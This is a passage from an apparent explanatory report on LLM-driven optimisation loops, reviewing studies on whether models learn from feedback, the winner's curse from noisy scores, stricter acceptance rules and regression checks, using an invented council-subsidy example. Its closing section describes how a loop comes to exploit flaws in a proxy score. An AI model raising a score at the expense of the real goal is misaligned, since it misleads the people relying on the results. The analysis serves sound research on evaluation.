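|---|---|
| No help | 0.717 |
| Fixed policy | 0.674 |
| Model diagnoses, rules decide | 0.607 |
| Model diagnoses and decides | 0.687 |

Zhong and colleagues credit the rules with making small, consistent changes, while the model's own settings moved back and forth. But the rules could only increase help. In all four runs, visits eventually reached both limits, and the rule for social events was never triggered. The fixed policy kept the chance of a visit at 30 per cent and the eligibility level at 0.6. The rules may therefore have scored better only because they provided more visits, which the score did not penalise. A fixed policy with the maximum number of visits from the first day would have been a more revealing comparison.

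The averages also hide differences between residents. Suppose half of the lonely residents mainly need events and the other half mainly need visits, and Llama rates the greater need at 1.0 and the lesser at 0.4. Both averages are then 0.7, so neither rule applies and nobody gets extra help, although every lonely resident has an urgent need. Separate figures for the two groups would show this.

The separation makes decisions easier to check. If a family asks why visits increased, the home can point to the average priority and the 0.75 threshold. It can't explain as easily why Llama gave a particular resident a priority of 0.8, and the rules use that rating as it is.

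## Does the model use the reported results or its prior beliefs?

Recent language models respond to the scores in their prompts, but much of their success can come from their prior beliefs. Some older models did as well with false results as with true ones.

Some of the PromptPO results showed that a planner can reach a good final result without learning from its scores. Suppose a planner ignores every score, but one in ten of the policies it proposes is excellent. The chance of at least one excellent policy in 20 proposals is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The loop keeps whichever policy scored highest, so the planner looks like a fast learner. The problem would appear only when its usual proposals stopped working and it kept making them.

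### Reassigning the scores

The main result of Chan and Mora Jimenez doesn't show whether the model used the reported results or its prior beliefs. In 36 runs of 20 trials each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro always found better settings than random search. In 35 of them it also beat a Bayesian optimiser, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far. However, the language model had more information, because its prompt described the physics problem and how each training run had gone.

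Part of the model's lead came before it received any feedback. Its median first proposal beat 91.7 per cent of random proposals. The best of 20 random proposals would typically beat about 95 per cent, so the first proposal alone does not explain the model's wins, but 20 different proposals from an equally good prior might. The prior depended only slightly on the physics. When the researchers replaced the description of one equation with another, the median learning rate in the first proposal doubled, but they detected no change in the other eleven settings.

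To test whether the scores mattered, the researchers returned to logged runs, reassigned the scores among the past configurations and asked for the next proposal again. They measured how far the new proposal a′ was from the original a:

d(a, a′) = (1/12) · (Σ_j |a_j − a′_j| + number of categorical settings that differ).

The sum covers eight numerical settings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other four are choices from a list, such as the training algorithm, and changing one adds 1/12, or about 0.083. A tenfold change in the learning rate covers a third of that setting's range, so it adds only 0.028.

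A model often answers the same prompt differently, so there would be some distance between its proposals even if the prompt stayed the same. The control kept the same scores but wrote them in scientific notation, for example 0.0129 as 1.29e-2. Reassignment moved the median proposal 0.085 further than the control did, about as much as changing one categorical setting. It moved proposals further than the control in all 18 runs tested. The control changed more characters in the prompt than reassignment did, so the model was responding to the values of the scores and not just to edited text.

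The effect also differed between settings. One setting determines how many steps ahead the network learns to predict. Reassignment changed it in 49.6 per cent of proposals, while repeating the original prompt changed it in 14.4 per cent. Reassignment hardly affected the choice of training algorithm.

However, a model that responds to feedback may still respond badly. Suppose a planner proposed a 60 per cent heating subsidy, and the reassigned scores favour 20 per cent. New proposals of 20 and 100 per cent would be equally far from the original, but only the first would follow the evidence. Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore do not claim that the model's response was rational or that it improved the final result.

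A council could run this test on its planner's records without trying any policy on residents. The test would be harder to apply to rulebooks, because they are two pages of prose with no list of twelve settings to compare.

### Hiding or falsifying the results

Other experiments tested whether a model achieves better outcomes when it is shown true results than when the results are hidden or false. Several involve a search for genes that affect some property of a cell. The model chooses a batch of genes, an experiment switches each one off, and a gene counts as a hit if the property changes. These studies took the results from existing datasets, so the researchers could repeat each search under different conditions.

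In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) gave models five rounds of 128 genes, chosen from more than 18,000. In some runs they randomly reassigned the results among the tested genes. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) used ten rounds of 100 genes, chosen from about 8,000, and added a condition without results.

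The table shows the average number of hits. The first three rows are averages over the five datasets used by Gupta and colleagues, and the last two rows come from Wainrib and colleagues. Hit numbers are not comparable between the two studies.

| Model | True results | No results | Reassigned results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | not tested | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | not tested | 30.0 |
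| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | not tested | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn from experimental results in their prompts. Their evidence is strongest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Picking 640 genes at random would find about 31 hits on average. Claude did much better than that, but it did just as well with false results, so its success must have come from its prior beliefs. Qwen2 did no better than chance even with true results, so false results could hardly have made it do worse.

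Wainrib and colleagues found the opposite with a newer model. Sonnet 4.6 found about nine more hits with true results than with no results. Once it found one member of a group of proteins that work together, it could test the others. False results led it to test the wrong groups, and on the three properties with the fewest hits, it found between 26 and 41 per cent fewer than with no results. The prompt also listed the most common opening letters of successful genes' names, so an ordinary program found some of the patterns for the model.

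The result for Sonnet 4.5 shows how a model might learn something but gain little because many of its proposals are invalid. About 45 per cent of the genes it proposed were not on the list it had to choose from, and a program replaced them with random ones. Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in only 9 per cent of its proposals, but it may also reason better or know more biology, so the comparison does not show how much each improvement helped. A planner could similarly draw the right conclusion from a trial but propose a tax that the rules do not allow.

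Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, revisited the dispute with a wider range of models and 20 gene experiments. They left the names of tested genes in the prompt but hid which ones were hits. Every language model did worse without this information, which supports Wainrib and colleagues. But a much smaller network trained on 1,349 earlier experiments gained far more from the results than the language models did, although it was relatively weak without them. The best approach used a language model for the first three rounds and the smaller network for the other seven, and found 5.67 times as many hits as random selection.

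*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which models chose settings for 30 machine-learning programs. Each model was given the result of the starting settings and then had five attempts to improve on them. A score of 0 means the final attempt matched the starting settings, and 1 means it reached the published result. When the researchers hid the results of the model's own attempts, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, and the share of programs it improved fell from 60 to 50 per cent.

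Random search scored −0.034 in the same test, so Qwen kept nearly half of its lead over random search even without feedback. The score counts the last attempt, even if an earlier one was better. In a loop that keeps the best attempt, hiding the results from the model might do less harm, because the program could still return to the best settings.

### Improving with wrong answers or no scores

Some loops improve a prompt even when the feedback is wrong. In methods based on "textual gradients", a model describes how an answer should change, then how the instruction should change to produce that answer, and then rewrites the instruction. The name is an analogy to gradient descent, with the written comments in place of the derivative. If the comments worked like a derivative, wrong answers should make the instruction worse.

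Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic (*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, 2025). They replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones, for instance by adding a random number to an arithmetic answer. Accuracy on new questions did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles but not on the other two tasks.

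Melcer and colleagues suggest that the loop mostly learned general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not answering "unknown". That would explain why a wrong answer can be more useful than none, since it still shows what form an answer should take. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. With 30 runs per condition, it had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect. The version that tested each new prompt before accepting it had only five runs and a 12 per cent chance of detecting such an effect.

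Other researchers have deliberately removed the scores from the prompt. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* that a limited list of scores fits many explanations of what to change, especially in a complicated program. Their method, HERO, shows the model only the task and the current program. The model proposes several separate edits, and ordinary software tests combinations of them and keeps the best.

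Suppose three edits would change a score by +3, +2 and −6, and their effects add up. A loop that must accept or reject them together would reject all three, because the net change is −1. HERO would keep the first two and gain 5. The scores still determine which edits the loop keeps, although the model never receives them.

On an easy version of the board game Othello, programs written by HERO won 97 per cent of games, compared with 90 and 93 per cent for two loops that show the model earlier scores. Against a harder opponent, HERO's programs won 85 per cent, and no other method won more than 15 per cent. Each method had the same number of steps but not necessarily the same number of trials, because HERO can test many combinations of edits in one step. Five edits, for example, give 31 possible combinations.

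The experiment also does not isolate the effect of hiding the scores. When Fu and colleagues turned off recombination, HERO's win rate against the harder opponent fell from 85 to 44 per cent. Much of the advantage therefore came from testing edits separately. A fairer comparison would test the same combinations but show the model the scores. Fu and colleagues do not claim that score information is useless.

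### When to expect learning

A planner should not always change its mind much after one result. Suppose its best guess of a policy's true score is m, with variance τ², and the reported score is y, with error variance σ². If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best new estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (y − m).

If τ is 5 points and σ is 10, the estimate should move only 20 per cent of the way towards the reported score. After 20 independent surveys of the same policy, it should move 83 per cent of the way towards their average. A model that barely responds to the first score may therefore be behaving sensibly, but if it still barely responds after 20 consistent scores, it is giving the reported results too little weight.

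Feedback should help most when results for tested candidates help predict results for untested ones. Gene groups have this property, and so do tax rates if a 30 per cent rate has similar effects to a 31 per cent rate. If each policy's effect is unrelated to the others', even a perfect learner can only remember which policy did best. Feedback also helps little if the first proposal is already close to the best possible.

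When a model's prior is weak, the reported results matter more, but the model may also be worse at using them. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fast programs for graphics chips and revise them using test results and advice. The number of working programs generally rose over the rounds in CUDA, a common language for such chips, but fell in TVM IR, a much rarer one. The researchers argue that feedback changes the prompt, but the model's frozen weights still determine how it interprets the feedback.

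The researchers also gave models 50 attempts to minimise unfamiliar mathematical functions. The models usually beat a standard evolutionary method when there were many good solutions, by 82 wins to 18 on average. On functions based on physical systems, where the best point was isolated, they lost by 60 to 40. In a separate test, the researchers showed the models ten random points, and the next proposal was always closest to the best of them. Staying near the best point requires using the scores, so the models were not ignoring them, but they did not explore widely enough.

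Whether a model uses its feedback also depends on the form of that feedback. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents that learn through text. Performance usually fell when they damaged detailed records of earlier successes, but often changed little when they damaged short summaries of lessons. In one set of web tasks, where agents had only summaries, removing the summaries lowered the success rate, but replacing them with unrelated text or meaningless symbols hardly lowered it.

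Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to vague summaries and partly to tasks the models could already solve from prior knowledge. A council that reads sensible lessons in its planner's memory should therefore not assume the planner follows them. Specific lessons can still have a strong effect, as the Omicron lessons did in the epidemic planner EpiWorld.

Most of these experiments concern genes, programs or software settings. The results suggest that newer models will use feedback on public policies too, but they do not show how much.

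### Blaming the wrong cause

A planner can use a score and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, which is called **misattribution**. Suppose a council raises its heating subsidy and opens an advice line for tenants in the same month, and average comfort rises by 5 points. The subsidy may have added all 5 points, or it may have lowered comfort by 3 while the advice line raised it by 8. A planner that raises the subsidy again because of the score would pass the reassignment test, but in the second case it would reduce comfort. The council would have to try the two changes separately to find out what each one does.

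Sometimes a low score reflects a problem with the benchmark rather than the candidate. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, studied agents that collect lessons from one task to the next. The lessons brought no consistent improvement on Toolathlon, a benchmark of varied tasks that require software tools. Hu then audited 74 tasks that agents often failed and found benchmark problems in all of them, but evidence of a fault in the agent's work in only 35. In the other 39, an agent that changed its behaviour because it had failed might have been responding to a benchmark problem rather than its own mistake.

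Hu selected these tasks because they had many failures, so the audit does not show how common faulty tasks are in the whole benchmark. It does suggest that faulty tasks are one reason why showing a model its failures may not help, as in OPRO's experiment with wrongly answered questions. A council has the same problem if comfort scores fall because one district's survey forms went missing.

A model can misdiagnose a failure even when it has a detailed record. In *HarnessBank*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 study the failures of a smaller Qwen model and revise its instructions and supporting software. In one case, Claude attributed the failures to missing knowledge, but the smaller model lacked the ability to do the task. The smaller model failed all 24 attempts at the task both before and after the revision, so the loop rejected the change.

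Luo and colleagues argue that a wrong diagnosis leads to at most one rejected revision, because the loop accepts a revision only if it improves the results. That is reasonable for software tests. In a town, residents also bear the effects of the failed trial, and rejecting the revision still does not reveal the real cause.

A planner that chooses the opposite of the right remedy can make results much worse. On difficult maths problems, two Qwen models often failed because they reasoned for too long, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash reasoned too little. A revision suited to Gemini raised its success rate by 15.3 percentage points, but a revision in the wrong direction lowered the larger Qwen model's success rate by 15.7 points. The two kinds of failure looked the same in the scores but different in the records of the models' reasoning.

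HarnessBank also checks that a revision took effect during the trial before crediting it with an improvement. A council could do the same by confirming that households had received the new subsidy before they were surveyed. This would keep it from crediting a higher score to a subsidy that hadn't yet arrived, though a milder month could still be the cause.

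## What happens when the score is noisy?

When scores are noisy, the candidate with the best score is probably both good and lucky. A loop that keeps that candidate will overstate its progress, an effect known as the **winner's curse**. In the invented example, this effect inflated the final heating policy's score by six points. It probably also explains part of OPRO's gap between training and test accuracy.

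### How large the exaggeration is

Hu and Tang derive a formula for the size of the exaggeration. Suppose a loop writes K new candidates, scores all of them on the same n test items and picks the best. An item is a question that a candidate answers rightly or wrongly. Candidate k's measured gain over the current candidate is

g_k = d_k + c + e_k.

The term d_k is candidate k's true gain. The error c is the same for every new candidate. For example, if the current candidate happened to do badly on these items, all the new ones look better by comparison. The error e_k is candidate k's own luck. The formula assumes that all three terms are independent and follow bell curves. The true gains have standard deviation s, and e_k has variance v/n, where v is the noise per item.

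The shared error moves all K measured gains by the same amount, so it can't affect which candidate wins. Around their common level, the measured gains have variance

σ² = s² + v/n.

The best of K draws from a bell curve lies κ standard deviations above the mean on average, where κ is 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore σκ. The share of the variance that comes from true differences,

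h² = s² / (s² + v/n),

is also the share of a measured lead that would survive on new items, on average. So the winner's true lead is h²σκ, and the rest of its measured lead,

(1 − h²)σκ,

is luck. If the loop has never used the items before, c averages zero, and the winner's reported gain over the current candidate is too high by the same amount.

For example, suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and v is 0.08, the value for two equally good candidates when only one of them is right on 16 per cent of items. With 16 items, the variance from luck is 0.08/16 = 0.005, a standard deviation of 7.1 points. That is more than twice the true spread, so h² is only 0.15.

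| Candidates | Items | Measured lead | True lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.6 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 256 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Trying more candidates finds a better one, but it also increases the exaggeration. More items improve both the choice and the report.

The exaggeration is larger among changes that a loop accepts, because it accepts only those that appear to help. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 7 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 7 points. The change will look like an improvement 16 per cent of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages almost 4 points, nearly 11 points above the true effect.

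### What happened over twenty rounds

Hu and Tang ran such loops with two Qwen2.5 models, which rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model received four examples of its mistakes and wrote four candidate instructions. The loop adopted the best candidate if it outscored the current instruction, a rule called **greedy acceptance**. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) and GSM8K (maths problems). Each loop used the same 16, 64 or 256 items in every round, and 600 other items served as a held-out test.

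The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, the loop was choosing mostly among rewrites that did not help, since only 4 to 39 per cent improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

The table shows the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points, averaged over eight runs. The excess is the final score on the reused items minus held-out accuracy.

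| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Scoring on more items clearly raised the true gain on TREC, which had a lot of room for improvement. On the other tasks, it mainly made the reported score more accurate. In the Banking77 loops with 16 items, the reported score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

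The formula can be checked against changes accepted in the first round, when the items were still new to the loop. With 16 items, the reported gains were 9.1 points too high on average, and the formula, adjusted for acceptance, predicted 9.0. The match was much looser for single tasks, such as Banking77, where the formula predicted 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9. The formula therefore gives a good idea of how large the overstatement is but can't correct the score of a particular loop.

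A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when the starting instruction already worked well. On TREC with 16 items, the reported gain was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6. A planner revising an existing tax code is in a similar position, because most of the easy improvements have already been made.

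Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by having a model analyse records of failures. The benefit of a larger test set was less clear for GEPA, because every item uses a call to the model. With the same number of calls on TREC, GEPA built up 91 candidates using 16 items but only 9 using 256. The true gains were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but the reported gains were 45.0 and 17.0. Testing many candidates on a few items can therefore find as good a prompt as testing a few candidates on many items, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how good that prompt is.

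### How a lucky candidate blocks better ones

A lucky score can also block later improvements, a problem Hu and Tang call **lock-in**. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60 per cent but scored 75 per cent on the loop's 16 items, with 12 correct. A new instruction with a true accuracy of 68 per cent would typically get 11 right, so the loop would reject it. More rounds on the same items would not remove the old instruction's advantage.

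Their runs are consistent with lock-in but don't show how much it worsens the results. In runs where they scored every candidate on the held-out items, the share of candidates that appeared better on the reused items fell from 61 per cent in the first round to 1.7 per cent in rounds 11 to 20. On the held-out items, 16 per cent of those later candidates appeared better, but most did so by less than 1.8 points. That is within the error of the held-out test, so many may not have been better.

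Lock-in may even protect a loop from harmful changes. In a small experiment on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new items every round instead of reusing the old ones. Over three runs, the loops with new items accepted 33 changes, of which 39 per cent were harmful, while the loops with reused items accepted 16, of which 25 per cent were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points with new items and 21.3 with reused ones. New items remove the advantage the current candidate got from a lucky score, but they also give every harmful candidate a new chance to score well by luck.

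In the worst case, a loop can lower accuracy even though every change it accepts appeared to raise it. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the loop tests four per round on 16 new items, with the same noise as before and no shared error. In 86 per cent of rounds, at least one rewrite will look like an improvement, so accuracy falls by about 1.7 points per round, or 17 points over ten rounds. With 256 items, the loop would still accept a harmful rewrite in 42 per cent of rounds.

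An early set of Banking77 runs seemed to show such a decline, with an average loss of 5.4 points. The decline did not reappear in the main experiment, where the loops ended only 0.6 points below their starting instruction.

### Stricter rules for accepting changes

One way to avoid harmful changes is to require stronger evidence before accepting any change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a betting test that compares the new candidate with the current one on the same items, ignoring those that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with an imaginary £1 and bets half its money on the new candidate at each remaining item. The money grows by half if the new candidate got the item right and halves if the current one did. The loop accepts the new candidate if the money reaches £20.

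If the new candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the expected total never exceeds £1 and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. This holds even if the loop checks the total after every item and stops as soon as it reaches £20. A candidate that wins every bet passes £20 on its eighth win, when the total rises from £17.09 to £25.63.

Shawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused items. In one experiment, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of them failed to raise accuracy on 120 fresh items. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run, and accuracy stayed close to where it started.

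However, many of the failed changes that greedy acceptance let through did no harm. With the largest model, it accepted about 13 changes per run, none of which raised accuracy on the fresh items, and accuracy ended exactly where it began. A simpler test with a fixed number of items also accepted less than one change per run, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence rather than from the betting.

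In another experiment, Shawn gave the models a harmful instruction that a rewrite could remove. PACE accepted only that rewrite, while greedy acceptance accepted it along with two or three other changes. When the instruction was less harmful, removing it added about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points on average, and greedy acceptance gained all 18. A strict test can miss real improvements, especially small ones.

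The one-in-20 limit also applies to each decision rather than to the whole run, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five of them on average. The limit no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same items, as Hu and Tang's loops do.

How strict a rule should be depends on the candidates. For a single decision with no shared error, Hu and Tang show that the best rule accepts a candidate if its measured gain exceeds

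−μ · e²/s²,

where μ is the average true gain of new candidates, s² the variance of their true gains and e² the variance of the measurement error. If new candidates lower accuracy by 1 point on average and the other numbers are as in the first example, the threshold is 5.6 points with 16 items and 0.35 with 256. If new candidates help on average, the threshold is negative, so the loop should accept some that score slightly worse.

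This explains why a fixed, strict rule can do badly. On TREC, where early rewrites usually helped, using a standard significance test with 16 items reduced the 1.5B model's gain by 7.4 points and the 7B model's by 12.3 points. Hu and Tang also tried a rule based on the formula, with μ and s estimated from earlier runs. When they tested single decisions on fresh items, this rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, but over whole runs it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be chance. Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance.

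None of the stricter rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Hu and Tang did not include PACE in their main experiment, but an earlier trial used a similar betting test. With 16 items, that test accepted no changes, so it avoided a loss on Banking77 but missed a gain of about 16 points on TREC.

### Measuring progress on fresh cases

Correcting a loop's reported gain is easier than correcting its search. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items had already used to score candidates. The check reduced the average overstatement of the gains from 10.8 points to zero.

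A single check is still imprecise, because its typical error was 5.7 points, while the average true gain was 6.2. A council that ran one loop and one check could therefore mistake a useless policy for a good one, although the check lacks the strong upward bias of the loop's own score. Detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred fresh items. If the council runs ten loops and picks the one with the best check, the items are no longer fresh, because that choice creates a new winner's curse.

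*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method called SIREN. It starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a set of items that the search did not use. It splits the items in half at random, uses one half to give each candidate a weight, and scores the weighted shortlist on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. The final number estimates how well the whole procedure, including its way of choosing, would do on new items.

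In tests on university-level maths questions with prompts from a random search, the highest score on the shortlist was 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN's estimate was almost exactly right. SIREN also correctly identified whether the search had beaten the default prompt in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 21 for the highest score.

However, the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. For example, prompts that score 40 and 30 per cent receive weights of about 52 and 48 per cent. This puts the reference close to the shortlist's average, so part of the 3.1 points could be the best prompt's real advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison reflects both errors and differences between rules. A council adopts one policy rather than a mixture, so it would learn more from a fresh test of that policy. SIREN's guarantees also assume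 a fixed shortlist and a rule that shifts the weights gradually, so they don't cover a rule that always picks the highest score.

The winner's curse also appears in more complex agents. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to rewrite the prompts of an agent that searches for information and writes reports with citations. Other language models scored the reports from 0 to 1. GEPA used 24 validation tasks to choose among seven candidates, and the winner scored 0.202 higher than the original prompts on those tasks. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the gain was only 0.079.

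The improvement was 0.123 larger on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones, and two kinds of luck could explain this gap. The winner scored 0.093 higher on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones, as the winner's curse predicts. The original prompts scored 0.030 lower on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones, which made the improvement look larger.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to training questions, but the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so those answers could hardly have helped there. They did not help much even on the training questions, where the winner gained 0.090. In two further runs, the held-out gains were 0.130 and 0.112, while the gaps were 0.160 and 0.034. The improvement was real in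 each run, but the validation score did not show how large it was.

### Whether gains add up

A loop that runs for years has to keep its earlier gains while it adapts to new problems. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested this with an agent that carries out difficult tasks on a computer. Three methods first improved the agent using 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent on all 22, and let each method improve it again.

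GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt, while Meta Harness rewrote the software around the model. RELAI-VCL could change both but rejected any change that made the agent worse at tasks it could already do. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with two trials per task.

| Method | 12 tasks, after first round | 22 tasks, before second round | 22 tasks, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
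| Original agent | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains built up only when the method checked for regressions during the search. They work for RELAI, the company whose method won, and their conclusion rests on small numbers. GEPA ended one success below the original agent in 44 trials. Its first gain, on 12 tasks, was two successes in 24 trials.

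The ranking may also be different on the new tasks alone. If the trials on the first 12 tasks count in both columns, as they seem to for RELAI-VCL, Meta Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 trials on the new tasks, RELAI-VCL in 13, the original agent in 10 and GEPA in 7. Meta Harness's changes would then have carried over at least as well as RELAI-VCL's, even though Meta Harness had no rule against regressions.

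GEPA's prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and contained details of particular tasks, so overfitting is a plausible explanation for its weak result. Still, each method had only one run, so the study is stronger evidence for testing on new tasks than for any one method.

A rule against regressions also depends on noisy scores. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time will fail two out of two trials a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. A loop that treats those failures as a regression could reject a good change, and two lucky successes could hide a real regression.

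Some reported gains may also come from making many attempts at the same tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares several methods using the same computing budget. Some rewrite the agent's instructions and software, while others make independent attempts at each task or revise earlier attempts. Hu and Tang report that the rewritten agents did not consistently beat the simpler methods.

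### Random seeds and societies as test items

When the candidate is a policy, each test item is a full run of a simulated society. Chance events in a run, such as who falls ill or which skills each worker has, depend on a number called the random seed, so the same tax schedule can score differently on different seeds. Testing a schedule on one seed is therefore like testing an instruction on one question, even if the simulation contains thousands of people. The search for rulebooks averaged the scores from only two runs per candidate.

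Simulating more people helps less than it might seem to, because everyone in a run shares the same epidemic or recession. Suppose a planner compares two policies in M different societies, with R runs in each society and N people in each run. If the sources of noise are independent, the variance of the measured difference is

[A + (B + C/N)/R] / M.

A is the variance in the true difference from one society to another, B is the variance from events that affect everyone in a run, and C is the variance from individual luck. The table assumes standard deviations of 4, 3 and 20 points for the three sources.

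| Societies | Runs in each | People in each run | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1.7 |

Ten societies of 100 people give a much better estimate than one society of 10,000, even though they have only a tenth as many people in total. More runs of the same society reduce the noise from shared events and individual luck, but they can't show whether the policy would work elsewhere. Similarly, a council that surveys more households after a mild month measures comfort in that month more precisely, but the weather still affects every answer.

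Hu and Tang tested tasks with fixed scoring rules, not simulated societies. They note that random outcomes within an item add further noise, which makes the winner's curse worse if the noise affects candidates differently. Lumer and colleagues tried to reduce one such source of noise by having the judges score every report three times. The results varied less between runs, but the average held-out gain was no higher (0.059, compared with 0.075 for a single scoring). This is weak evidence because each version was run only twice, but judging the same 24 tasks repeatedly could not make them more representative.

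A held-out test of a policy therefore needs new seeds, and also new societies if the policy is meant to work in different conditions. The rule requiring everyone to contribute 10 tokens failed when the multiplier fell, but it would probably have passed a test that changed only the seeds.

Such tests take many runs, but a loop can use fewer by testing weak candidates less. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for prompts. In its simplest form, a program scores every candidate on a few items, drops the worse half, doubles the number of items for the rest, and repeats. With eight policies, it could test all of them on 4 seeds, the best four on 8 and the best two on 16. Because the remaining policies keep their earlier results, this takes 64 runs, compared with 128 for testing all eight on 16 seeds.

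A good policy may be eliminated because of bad luck on its first four seeds. Schneider and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the process from different starting points, some with many candidates and few items, others with few candidates and many items. The surviving policy has still been selected through several noisy comparisons, so its score will tend to be too high until the planner tests it on seeds not used in those comparisons.

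## What happens when the score is only a stand-in for the goal?

A loop can raise its score without getting closer to its goal if the score measures something else. More measurements cure a noisy score but not a wrong one. The score of candidate x can be written as

y = G(x) + b(x) + e,

where G(x) is how well x serves the goal, b(x) is a systematic error and e is chance. Averaging 100 independent trials cuts the typical size of e to a tenth but leaves b(x) as it was. In the heating example, a flawless survey of every household would still favour a 60 per cent subsidy over the 40 per cent that was best for the worst-off. A held-out test with new households would give the same answer.

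A systematic error in the score does harm only if it favours some candidates over others. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four reasons. One is noise, which produces lucky winners. The other three would remain even with a perfect survey:

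- The score may omit something that matters only at the extremes. Average comfort and the comfort of the worst-off rise together up to a 40 per cent subsidy and then part.
- Conditions may change once the loop pushes far enough, for instance when the subsidy uses up the whole repair budget.
- The score may not cause the outcome it goes with. If warm homes tend to have high thermostat settings, a council that scored policies by those settings might pay people to turn up the heating in draughty flats.

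### How a loop finds the flaw

The loop can exploit a flaw in the score even if the model has no information about the flaw. The model's proposals vary, and a few happen to score higher because of it. The loop keeps these, and the next prompt presents them as successes to build on. The exploit is then in the prompt, so later proposals can repeat it without any change to the model's weights.

Wahi illustrates the selection step with five possible answers. The score is nearly right for the common answers and badly wrong for the rare ones.

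| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

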